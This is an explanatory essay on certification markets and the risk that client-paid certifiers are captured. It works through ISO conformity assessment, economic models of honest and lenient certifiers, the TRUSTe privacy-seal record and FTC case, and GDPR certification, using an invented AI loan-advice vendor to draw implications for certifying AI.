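# Certification markets and certifier capture: what privacy seals, product safety and ISO certificates imply for AI

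## How certification works and who pays for it

Certification is a written statement by an outside body, after an assessment, that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Manufacturers have long used certificates as evidence of electrical safety, energy efficiency or quality control, and companies that build or sell artificial intelligence now show them to customers too. The company showing the certificate usually chose the certifier and paid for the assessment. This client-pays model is the normal way to run a certification market, and much of the worry about AI certificates is about whether a certifier can judge a company fairly while depending on that company's fees.

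### Who does the checking

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations that publish jointly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, and classifies it by who does it. A software company that tests its own product performs a first-party assessment. A bank that tests the product before buying it, or a consumer group that tests it on behalf of users, performs a second-party assessment. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. Only a third party can certify, so a company's statement that its own product meets the requirements is called a declaration.

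The distinction between first and third party is thinner than it sounds, because the same company can pay both. A consultant who carries out a company's internal audit counts as first party, since the company controls the work. A certifier that the same company hires counts as third party, because ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's "control or authority", regardless of who pays.

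### One certificate, from end to end

Tessel, an invented company, sells a program that answers bank customers' questions about loans. A bank is considering buying the program and wants evidence that Tessel has it under control.

A scheme owner writes the certification criteria and the rules for issuing certificates. ISO writes such criteria but does not certify anyone, according to its *Conformity assessment* web page, so a company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" got its certificate from another organisation. A scheme owner can also be a government, a trade association or the certifier itself. Combining the roles of scheme owner and certifier carries a risk. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) saw a moral hazard in a Danish labelling programme, then under development, in which one organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria,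 review the applications and do the audits.

Tessel chooses a certifier and signs a contract with it. The certifier's auditors examine Tessel's procedures and records and report their findings. Bureau Veritas' *The certification process* describes how one large certifier handles the next steps. The client has a limited time to correct any faults, and the certifier then reviews the findings and decides whether to grant the certificate.

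An accreditation body, usually a national one, formally recognises that a certifier is competent and impartial. A certifier typically needs this recognition to offer legitimate certificates, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group. The national bodies recognise one another's work through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. It took over from two older forums on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page of the international bureau of weights and measures.

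The bank pays Tessel, Tessel pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so the accreditation body, like the certifier, collects fees from the organisation it assesses. *Accreditation costs*, published by the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, gives indicative prices for 2026–27. A small certifier would pay £1,796 to apply, £11,437.50 for the initial assessment, £10,218.75 in each of three surveillance years and £12,186.25 for reassessment in the fourth, or about £56,000 in total. In return, UKAS assessors visit the certifier, read its files and watch it at work. Once the accreditation is in place, they normally watch only one client assessment a year, so they know most of the certifier's work from its files.

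Each party further from Tessel sees less of its program. Tessel knows the program, or can find out. The auditors see a sample of Tessel's records, the accreditation body sees a sample of the auditors' work, and the bank sees only a certificate. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), a set of slides from another accreditation body, explains that a certifier must disclose how its process works and whether a client's certificate is valid, but must keep the client's proprietary information confidential. The bank also has no contract with the certifier, whose enforceable agreement is with Tessel.

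### Rules about the fee

The people who run the system know this. IAS says that "a client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality," and its slides list four ways an assessment can go wrong. An auditor might go easy on Tessel to keep the contract (self-interest), because she helped design the procedures she is now judging (self-review), because she has come back every year and likes the people (familiarity), or because Tessel's managers pressure her (intimidation).

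The rules are strictest about certifiers reviewing their own work. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the clauses that a certifier of AI management systems must satisfy. The certifier may not sell management-system consultancy. If it has done a company's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. Extra clauses for AI forbid it to advise its certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and the ban on internal audits applies even if the certifier calls one an "inspection". If a consultant advertises that certification is faster or cheaper through this certifier, the certifier must stop the claim.

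Clients still pay the certifier's fee. A certifier must evaluate its sources of income and show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but the rule doesn't define how much dependence is too much. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), judged it acceptable for a certifier to work for a single client, or to have only one more important client, as long as it manages the threat in its own risk analysis. In such cases ACCREDIA would increase its surveillance and examine the balance sheet. It ruled out management-system consultancy altogether. For some other paid services, such as lending a client a data protection officer, ACCREDIA admitted that its assessors find it "almost impossible" to get the relevant figures from a certifier's accounts. On this evidence, the system restricts the other services a certifier sells to its clients much more strictly than its financial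 dependence on them.

The AI clauses that NABCB reproduces require certifiers to have liability cover, or an equivalent, in proportion to the turnover of the clients they audit. Having their own money at stake might give certifiers a reason to be careful. But according to a note, the cover is for damage from a breach of organisational obligations under the standard, not for product liability, so a borrower whom Tessel's program misleads about a loan shouldn't count on it.

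### What the certificate covers

A product certificate would attest that a specific version of Tessel's program meets specific requirements. A management-system certificate concerns how Tessel runs its work. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), which sets the rules for certifiers of management systems, it demonstrates that the system meets the standard, that it can consistently achieve the company's own stated policy and objectives, and that the company has put it into effect. How often the program misquotes an interest rate matters for this certificate only if Tessel has set itself a relevant target. A personal certificate attests to the knowledge or skill of an individual, such as Tessel's safety engineer. Cihon and colleagues saw little value in certifying individuals in AI, partly because methods change so fast that the certified knowledge becomes outdated.

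The working group behind the Schwartz Reisman Institute report warned that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, is a management-system standard. The group also warned that some assessments use guidance documents as pass-or-fail criteria, although most of these documents were never intended for that use and may be much less thorough than real criteria would be.

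Tessel may have other documents to show the bank. A test result is a measurement, such as the program giving the wrong rate in 3 of 200 questions. An audit report describes what the auditors examined and which faults they found. A certificate reduces the assessment to a verdict, and a self-declaration offers the same kind of verdict based only on Tessel's word. The bank learns most from the audit report and the test results, which it will probably have to ask for.

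A certificate also has a scope, the range of things it covers. Tessel might get certification for the team that builds its loan program, then sell the bank a different program built by a different team. The audit would be honest and the certificate accurate, but the bank would learn almost nothing about the program it bought. Even within the scope, IAS notes, an audit relies on sampling and can't guarantee full conformity.

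After issuing a certificate, Bureau Veritas checks the client in a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and reassesses it fully every three years. If the client no longer meets the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Some certifiers began issuing one-year certificates within the three-year cycle, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled that this breaks the standard, because the expiry date on the certificate has to match the cycle.

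Annual visits work better for factories than for programs that change every week. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report lists gradual version changes and shifting data among the features of AI that are poorly suited to established assessment methods. Cihon and colleagues recommended continuous assessment by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents.

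### Why sellers pay for proof

George Akerlof's 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'" is the classic account of the problem that certificates address, with used cars as the example. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, and owners of good cars won't sell at that price.

The same arithmetic applies to Tessel's market. Suppose half the loan programs on offer are careful work, worth £100 to a bank and costing £80 to supply, and half are careless, worth £40 and costing £20. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £70. Careful vendors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and the bank, realising that only careless programs remain, offers £40. Now add a certificate that only careful vendors can get. The price of a certified program can rise to £100, and a careful vendor would pay up to £20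 for the certificate. Sellers therefore have an innocent reason to pay for certification, since they gain most from showing what they know about their programs. Even an imperfect certifier can keep careful vendors in the market. Leaving its fee aside, it can pass up to half of the careless vendors before the average certified program is worth less than £80 and the careful ones leave again.

Cihon and colleagues made the corresponding case for AI. Some qualities of a system, such as fairness across many kinds of user, show up only after repeated observation. These are called credence attributes. Others, called "Potemkin attributes", can't be observed from outside at all, such as whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release. Checking them takes inside information, which a certifier can demand but an ordinary customer can't. *Market Development* (2024), from the US telecommunications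 agency NTIA, suggested that certification could help a market for trustworthy AI to grow, as the Energy Star label did for efficient appliances, but named legitimacy and credibility as a major challenge. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of certifying AI. A laboratory can measure an appliance's electricity use, whereas in 2021 Cihon and colleagues described the methods for verifying fairness, transparency, safety and security as still under development.

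### Three outcomes and how to recognise them

*Certificate shopping* means choosing a certifier, a scheme or a scope because it is likely to give a favourable result. It is suggested when a client fails with one certifier and soon passes with another without changing anything, or when business shifts over time towards the certifiers that have been most lenient with comparable clients. A change of certifier is weak evidence on its own, because the new one may be cheaper or nearer.

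A *marketing label* helps sales but gives its readers little information about the quality they care about. To show that a certificate is a marketing label, a study has to find both that it brings in customers or a higher price and that its holders do no better on an independent measure than similar companies without it. A high pass rate isn't enough evidence, because companies that expect to fail may never apply, and those that do apply get time to correct their faults.

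A certificate gives *real assurance* if its holders are measurably better on the certified quality than non-holders, or if they improve because of the assessment. Researchers can test for the difference by comparing holders with non-holders. To test for improvement, they have to follow companies from before certification to after it, alongside similar companies that didn't seek a certificate. The bank will be content with either. A government that wants certification to make AI safer needs companies to improve, because a certificate that only identifies careful vendors doesn't directly change anyone's behavior.

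One certificate can fit two of these descriptions. Tessel's procedures could be better than its rivals' while its program misleads just as many borrowers as theirs do. The certificate would then give real assurance about procedures, but it would be a marketing label to anyone who reads it as a promise about loans. A market can also sort good vendors from bad on average despite some shopping, as the arithmetic above shows.

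### Telling capture from its lookalikes

A certified product can do harm for several reasons that are hard to tell apart from outside, though people tend to blame the fee the certifier was paid. One possible reason is certifier capture, in which dependence on clients biases a certifier's judgement in their favour.

| Cause | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The certifier goes easy on a client because it needs the client | Leniency grows with the client's value to the certifier, and shrinks when somebody else chooses or pays |
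| Fraud | Somebody fabricates evidence, or issues a certificate with no real assessment behind it | Invented records, copied findings, audits that never took place |
| Incompetence | Auditors lack the skill to judge what they see | Errors that bear no relation to who the client is or what it pays |
| Narrow scope | The certifier does its job, and the harm arises outside what it checked | A repeat assessment agrees with the certificate |

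Cihon and colleagues use "symbol-substance decoupling" for cases where a certificate misdescribes its object, and "means-ends decoupling" for cases where the object meets the criteria but the criteria fail to serve their purpose. A back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the assessment, is a good way to tell the two apart. If the second assessor agrees with the first and the product still does harm, the criteria or the scope were too narrow, and a more independent certifier would have issued the same certificate.

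If the assessors disagree, finding out why is harder, because capture, fraud and incompetence can all produce a false certificate. Mistakes that favour the client are limited evidence of capture, since an incompetent auditor also tends to overlook real faults more often than she reports imaginary ones. In a fraud, the client may have acted alone and deceived the certifier with forged records. A certifier that wins business by selling short, cheap audits will end up with auditors too rushed to find much. In any single file this looks like incompetence, although competition for clients caused it. Better evidence of capture comes from comparing the same auditors' work for clients who matter more and less to their employer, or from changing only who chooses and pays the auditors.

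## Why a paid certifier may be honest, lenient or captured

A certifier paid by its clients still has a financial reason to fail some of them, because no client will pay for a certificate that customers don't believe. This reputation argument depends on whether the certifier would lose more from being exposed later than it earns from a false pass now.

### The price of a false pass

Suppose Tessel's loan program fails its assessment, and Tessel offers the certifier something worth b to pass it anyway. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers the false pass, and p the yearly profit that the certifier would then lose. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of £1 due in a year. Losing p every year from next year onwards costs p × (d + d² + d³ + ...), which adds up to p × d/(1−d). The certifier refuses if

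q × d/(1−d) × p ≥ b.

Suppose a certifier earns £1,000,000 a year, has a discount factor of 0.9 and faces a 5% chance of discovery. Exposure would cost it future profits worth £9 million today. 5% of that is £450,000, so it turns down any offer below that amount. If competition cuts the yearly profit to £100,000, the threshold falls to £45,000. An offer of £100,000 would then succeed, even if the auditors and their training stayed the same.

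The offer needn't be cash. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, notes that Arthur Andersen, the accountant that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly got lucrative additional contracts instead of direct bribes. A client can also threaten to leave. Then b is the client's future business, and the term d/(1−d) cancels from both sides. The certifier holds firm only if the client's share of its profit is no larger than q, the chance of discovery. If q is 5%, a client that supplies 10% of the profit can get a false pass by threatening to leave, but one that supplies 3% can't. By this measure ACCREDIA was lenient in accepting certifiers with a single client, since such a certifier would refuse only if discovery were certain. The extra surveillance that ACCREDIA promised for these certifiers would raise q, but almost certainly not to 100%.

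The condition makes several assumptions, some of them shaky:

- Discovery comes quickly. If it takes five years longer, the same loss counts for only 59% as much, and the £450,000 threshold falls to about £266,000.
- The certifier decides as a single, patient owner would. A manager who expects to leave soon might value next year's profit at half of this year's, which brings the threshold down to £50,000.
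- Exposure destroys the profit for good.
- Nothing else deters the certifier. Fines, damages and conscience would all raise the threshold.

### One certifier or several

Strausz turned the reputation argument into a full model. In each period, a new producer arrives with a product worth between 0 and 1 to consumers, and only the producer knows its value. For a fee, the certifier can measure that value exactly. It can also take a bribe and certify the product as worth 1. Consumers learn the truth after buying, and after one lie they never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if the inequality above holds with q equal to 1. Certain discovery deters lying far more than a 5% chance of discovery does.

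Keeping a certifier honest can require a fee higher than a monopolist would choose for profit alone. Uncertified products sell at their average value. A higher fee leaves some better products uncertified, which raises that average, so a bad producer gains less from a false certificate and will pay less for one. The effect is small, though. If testing costs nothing and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe, the monopolist's preferred fee keeps it honest at discount factors above about 0.857, and the best fee for keeping it honest lowers that threshold only to 0.854.

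In Strausz's model, a certifier can take a bribe from only one producer at a time, but if it is caught, it loses the business of all of them. Two certifiers that share the market each have less to lose, so each must earn more per job to stay honest. Strausz concluded that price competition tends to leave a single certifier, which charges the lowest fee at which customers can still believe it. The same logic explains why producers use certifiers at all. If ten producers take turns to sell, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.96 to stay truthful about its own products, whereas a certifier that serves all ten needs only 0.854.

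Two of the model's assumptions fit Tessel's market badly. Strausz's consumers see every certifier's fee and distrust a certifier whose fee is too low to keep it honest. The bank doesn't know what Tessel paid, so a certifier could undercut the honest price without raising suspicion. The model also assumes that each lie is exposed before the next client arrives. With the numbers above, a certifier that sells 20 false passes at once has a 64% chance that at least one is discovered, but it can lose its reputation only once. Its expected loss is about £5.8 million, or £289,000 per pass, so it would refuse to sell one false pass for £300,000 but would sell twenty at that price each. Size therefore does less to keep a big certifier honest if its false passes take years to come to light.

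Strausz also concluded that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated accounting from consulting in the United States after Enron, might make capture easier, because auditors without consulting income have less to lose if they are exposed. The same objection applies to the ban on certifiers selling management-system consultancy. But if a certifier also consults for a client it assesses, that client provides a larger share of its profit and can put more pressure on it by threatening to leave. Only consulting for companies that the certifier doesn't assess would clearly strengthen its independence, though it might later have to judge its own advice.

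### Shopping among honest certifiers

A certification market can mislead customers even if every certifier is honest and none is lenient, because a client that fails with one certifier can try another. Suppose a careless program has a 20% chance of passing any one assessment, and its vendor tries three independent certifiers. The program fails all three with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, so it passes at least one with probability 48.8%.

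Suppose also that a careful program passes each assessment 80% of the time, and that half of all programs are careful. If vendors get one attempt, a customer who sees a certificate can be 80% confident that the program is careful. If vendors get up to three attempts and hide their failures, that figure drops to 67%. If they disclose their failures, the customer can be 80% confident that a program is careful if it passed on the first attempt, 50% if it passed on the second, and 20% if it passed on the third.

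These differences can decide whether the market survives. In the earlier example, careful programs were worth £100 and cost £80 to supply, and careless ones were worth £40. Ignoring fees, the average certified program is worth £88 if vendors get one attempt and about £80.20 if they get three. A fourth honest certifier would lower the average to £77.70, which is less than a careful program costs to supply, so careful vendors would leave.

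Real assessments are rarely independent. Certifiers that use the same checklist make the same mistakes, which keeps a careless vendor's chances closer to 20%. But a vendor that knows which certifiers are lenient will start with them. Greater accuracy helps a great deal. If each certifier passed only 5% of careless programs, three independent attempts would succeed 14% of the time. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) built a theory of credit ratings around this link between accuracy and shopping for a certifier. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes it as a theory in which rating agencies report truthfully, but noisier ratings give issuers more opportunity to shop at the expense of naive investors.

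Farhi, Lerner and Tirole found conditions under which sellers first apply to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, rather than to the easiest one, and try a less demanding one if it turns them down. Sellers risk little by starting with the demanding certifier, because buyers won't learn of a rejection.

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why a seller might choose a strict certifier. In the model, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the seller, and customers know it. A strict certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more people. Suppose Tessel has a 40% chance of passing a strict certifier, whose certificate would win it 30 banks, and a 90% chance of passing a lenient one, whose certificate would win it 10. Tessel can expect 12 banks from the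 first and 9 from the second, so it chooses the strict certifier. If Tessel were so well regarded that either certificate would win it 30 banks, it would choose the lenient certifier and expect 27. Lerner and Tirole found that, in general, sellers with more attractive products go to friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. They didn't regard every such choice as a failure for regulators to correct, and they found that partial regulation could make society worse off.

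### When the certifier itself inflates

Bolton and colleagues modeled a market in which issuers shop for ratings and rating agencies may lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency then proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Issuers don't buy bad ratings, so an agency earns nothing by reporting bad news honestly. Sophisticated investors understand this, while trusting ones take ratings at face value.

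The agency inflates its ratings if the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. This is the honesty condition again, with the fee in place of b. Inflated ratings are more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail, and for large or repeat issuers. An agency's long record of accuracy gives only limited assurance that its ratings will stay accurate. Bolton and colleagues cite a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which an agency builds its reputation by rating accurately, then exploits it by selling inflated ratings.

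In the model of Bolton and colleagues, the best outcome comes from making the issuer pay before it knows the rating and making the agency publish every rating. Paying first removes the agency's reward for inflating ratings, and mandatory publication stops issuers from shopping for a favorable one. But an agency that has already been paid has little reason to invest in accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues also wanted oversight of its methods. A certifier that charges for an audit whether the client passes or fails already meets part of this prescription, though it still wants to sell the client the next audit.

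### Honest certificates that reveal little

An honest certifier can still choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum. For example, in a market where the value of programs is spread evenly from £0 to £100, a certifier might give the same certificate to every vendor that pays. If customers assume that an uncertified program is worth nothing, every vendor will pay up to £50, the average value of a certified program, to be certified. The certifier then collects nearly all the value in the market without lying, but its certificate is only a marketing label, because customers learn nothing about which programs are better.

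Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, found that the result holds only where better information would redistribute money without changing which products people make and buy, and where the certifier can't charge different fees for different grades. If the certifier can charge different fees, they found, full disclosure is always among its most profitable choices.

Sellers prefer simple certificates too. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. But Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Opacity and Honest Certification*, argue that less precise certificates reduce the bribe a client will pay. The seller of a worthless program gains more from a false score of 100 than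 from a false "pass" shared with programs worth £75 on average. A pass-or-fail certificate is therefore poor evidence of capture, and may even protect against it.

### Would it help if the customer paid?

Charging customers instead of sellers could make a certifier less dependent on the firms it certifies. Stahl and Strausz argued that it also gives customers less information, even when every certifier is honest. When sellers pay, the good ones buy certificates, so customers can treat a missing certificate as a warning, whereas customers who have to pay learn something only when they buy a check.

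To illustrate their model, suppose 40% of programs are good, worth £100 to a bank and costing £55 to make, and the rest are bad, worth £20 and costing nothing to make. When vendors pay for certification, a monopoly certifier charges £45, every vendor with a good program pays it, and the bank knows that any uncertified program is bad.

When the bank pays, the certifier charges £20 per check. Good vendors quote a price of £60, and two-thirds of the bad ones bluff by quoting the same. Half of the programs quoted at £60 are therefore bad, and the bank checks two out of three of them before buying. If it checked every program, bad vendors would stop bluffing, and checking would become a waste of money. One in six of the programs quoted at £60 is a bad one that the bank buys unchecked. The certifier prefers this outcome because demand for its checks is highest when the bank is least sure whether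 a program is good.

The argument is weaker in markets where customers, like the trusting investors in the ratings model, don't see a missing certificate as a warning. It also assumes that sellers know their own quality. For example, a developer that has never measured how its program treats unusual borrowers reveals little by staying uncertified.

Most importantly, Stahl and Strausz left out capture. They pointed out that a bad seller wants to bribe the certifier whoever pays the fee, and concluded that switching to customer payment makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay. Their result therefore shows the disadvantage of switching, but not whether seller payment worsens capture enough to justify it. They also made an exception for subsidised testers such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which sells its product tests to consumers. Customer payment can be better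 when a subsidy pushes the price of a check far enough below its cost.

### Does competition discipline certifiers or starve them?

Competition can make certifiers reveal everything in Lizzeri's model, but in Strausz's it threatens the profit that keeps them honest. Much of the disagreement depends on what b consists of.

If the reward for a false pass is the certifier's own fee, competition reduces both the fee and the profit the certifier risks by cheating. Suppose the fee falls from £300,000 to £30,000 while the profit at stake falls from £1,000,000 to £100,000. The certifier refuses in both cases, because the fee would have to exceed £450,000 in the first case and £45,000 in the second to make a false pass worthwhile. Bolton and colleagues found that, in a two-period version of their model, the same condition decides whether one agency or two will rate truthfully. If the reward is a share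 of what the client gains by selling a bad product, as in Strausz's model, competition among certifiers doesn't reduce it. If the reward is the client's continued business, competition creates the temptation, because the client can threaten to leave only when there is another certifier to use.

Competition also lets issuers shop for ratings. Bolton and colleagues found that two truthful agencies serve investors worse than one truthful agency, because the issuer can publish the better rating and hide the other. But two truthful agencies are still better for investors than a monopoly that inflates its ratings.

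A monopoly certifier can earn enough to be honest and still have little reason to be. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, argued that barriers to entry both support and undermine accurate certification. New certifiers need years to earn trust, and customers find it costly to switch, so the established certifier earns profits worth protecting (a "rent cushion"). But it also knows that its customers won't leave over a single failure, so it can save money by letting quality slip until they are almost ready to leave. A monopoly that earns £1,000,000 a year but would lose only a tenth of its business if exposed has £100,000 of profit at stake. Its threshold is £45,000, just as it was under fierce competition.

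Barnett warned that easier entry or heavier liability can backfire by eroding the profits that give certifiers a reason to stay honest. He saw more promise in nonprofits, mutuals and partnerships, which limit what managers and owners can extract from customers who are slow to leave. Nearly all the leading certifiers in finance had abandoned these forms in the years before the 2008 crisis. The timing is suggestive, but Barnett didn't think it justified making these forms compulsory.

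In 2004, Strausz considered actual cases of capture relatively rare, while Barnett, writing after the financial crisis, described certifier failures as so regular that they should surprise nobody. Counting scandals won't settle the disagreement, because the count leaves out false passes that nobody discovers. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, then on average 19 out of 20 never become a scandal.

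The case against competition looks stronger when the client chooses and pays the certifier. Certifiers then compete to please the client, and the people who rely on the certificate don't see the fee or the client's failed attempts to get certified. Competition should do more good where customers can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones and reject the lenient ones' certificates.

### Conditions that the cases can test

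Some of these conditions concern honesty, and others concern whether an honest certificate tells its readers anything.

| Model | What it requires | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strausz | Quick discovery of false passes, and profits large enough to be worth protecting | Certifiers with thin margins and many rivals are as strict as profitable, dominant ones |
| Bolton and colleagues | A fee that doesn't depend on the result, and publication of every result | Certifiers stay just as lenient after both changes |
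| Skreta and Veldkamp | Assessments precise enough that a second certifier would usually agree | Clients gain as much from shopping where assessments agree as where they don't |
| Lerner and Tirole | Customers who know which certifiers are strict and give their certificates more weight | Little-known sellers win as many customers with a lenient certificate as with a strict one |
| Lizzeri | Rival certifiers, if certificates are to show more than a minimum standard | A monopoly publishes detailed grades, or rivals publish only passes |
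| Stahl and Strausz | Sellers who know their own quality, and customers who treat a missing certificate as a warning | Uncertified sellers get the same price as certified ones |
| Barnett | Profits worth protecting, and customers able to leave a certifier that fails them | Certifiers with locked-in customers keep their standards up anyway |

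## Privacy seals: TRUSTe and GDPR Article 42

In the late 1990s, American websites began to buy certificates for their privacy practices. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, founded by reputable companies that preferred private certification to federal regulation. Its clients, including Microsoft and eBay, displayed its seal on their pages. TRUSTe eventually charged clients up to $7,999 a year. It published a list of its members, so outsiders could check whether they behaved better than other websites.

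### Certified and less trustworthy

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, made this comparison for about half a million of the web's most popular sites, using traffic data from a large US internet provider. Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. One of its programs gave a fresh email address to each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. Another installed every download on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Others looked for scams, security exploits and links to bad sites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

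| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it.

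Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. When a certifier checks little, bad sites apply for its seal more readily than good ones, and they get it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own answers and had reported revoking only two seals in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about its members and didn't require any changes in response. If one complaint in a hundred had been justified, it should have required 34 changes. One member, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and a test email address submitted to it received 485 emails a week.

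TRUSTe's members did significantly worse even when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, then looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. These checks were needed because popular or complicated sites might have had more ways to fail the tests. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), the journal version, has the same central result. The size of the gap depends on the sample, however. Of all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January 2006, including those outside the popular half-million sites, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

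That share had grown as TRUSTe expanded. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later. Edelman suggested that the first, respectable members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until visitors noticed. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because Edelman rated former members by their current behaviour. A site that had sent spam in 2000 and since reformed would count as trustworthy.

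TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor wasn't an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe would err the other way. It said that two of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in its program, and that a third had appeared on its client list because of a database error.

TRUSTe was right that the two organisations measured different things. Its rules didn't restrict adware, the number of emails a site could send or links to bad sites. Many of the 50 untrustworthy sites might therefore have met its criteria, which would mean the criteria were too narrow. But users seemed to read the seal as a sign of good business practice in general, and for them it was a marketing label. Edelman also cites research on comparison-shopping sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

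The fee alone can't explain TRUSTe's record. BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, also charged clients up to $7,000 a year, and it didn't restrict spam or adware either. Yet only three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. That difference isn't statistically significant, though the contrast with TRUSTe is large. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, and it evaluated them in detail. It was also slow, with only 631 certificates issued and a backlog of applicants, and it eventually closed the privacy program to new ones.

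### The reviews TRUSTe skipped

In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its clients every year, but according to the FTC's complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also failed to make clients stop describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The settlement, which became final in March 2015, also required TRUSTe to keep detailed records for ten years of its work under a children's privacy law (FTC, 2015).

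TRUSTe's chief executive described the problems as isolated, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10% of its reviews, according to *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. If so, there were more than 10,000 reviews in the period, but the percentage does not measure how thorough they were.

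TRUSTe's settlement payment came to less than $200 per missed review. If a review cost more than that in staff time, skipping it would have saved money even if TRUSTe had been certain to be caught, unless getting caught also drove clients away. In Strausz's model, customers never trust a certifier again after one lie. When TRUSTe settled, sites as popular as NFL.com were displaying its seal, and the FTC let it continue certifying companies under the children's privacy law.

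Edelman called TRUSTe "captured" because its clients paid it, and pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers earn nothing by rejecting an applicant. That is a motive for leniency, but neither Edelman nor the FTC reported that TRUSTe was more lenient with its more valuable clients. The case also counts against relying on certifiers being non-profits, which Barnett thought promising. Edelman's 2006 figures and the first missed reviews both date from when TRUSTe was a non-profit, which it remained until 2008.

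### Certification under the GDPR

The European Union put privacy certification under public supervision. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a bank uses Tessel's program to answer borrowers, the bank is the controller and Tessel will usually be its processor. Either can apply for a certificate under Articles 42 and 43, which work as follows:

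1. A scheme owner writes criteria and submits them to a national data protection authority.
2. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, gives an opinion. The national authority can then approve the criteria for its own country. Alternatively, the EDPB can approve them as a European Data Protection Seal, which is valid throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).
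3. The data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both accredit certifiers. In Luxembourg, the data protection authority, CNPD, audits each applicant, charges it a fee, accredits it for five years and audits it again every year. France leaves this job to its accreditation body, under an agreement with the data protection authority that CNIL's *Deliberation 2025 064 du 10 juillet 2025* (2025) mentions.
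4. The company chooses an accredited certifier and must give it all the information and access it needs.
5. Under Article 42, the certificate lasts at most three years, though the company can renew it. If the company stops meeting the requirements, the certifier or the authority must withdraw the certificate.

A certificate covers particular uses of data. According to Europrivacy, a whole company can't get one. Europrivacy is a general-purpose scheme that its owner describes as suitable for artificial intelligence, so Tessel could seek a certificate for how its program handles borrowers' data. The certificate would cover matters such as whether Tessel keeps the data longer than necessary, but not whether the program quotes the right interest rate. The EDPB's register includes schemes for cloud services and for processors, but none specifically for AI.

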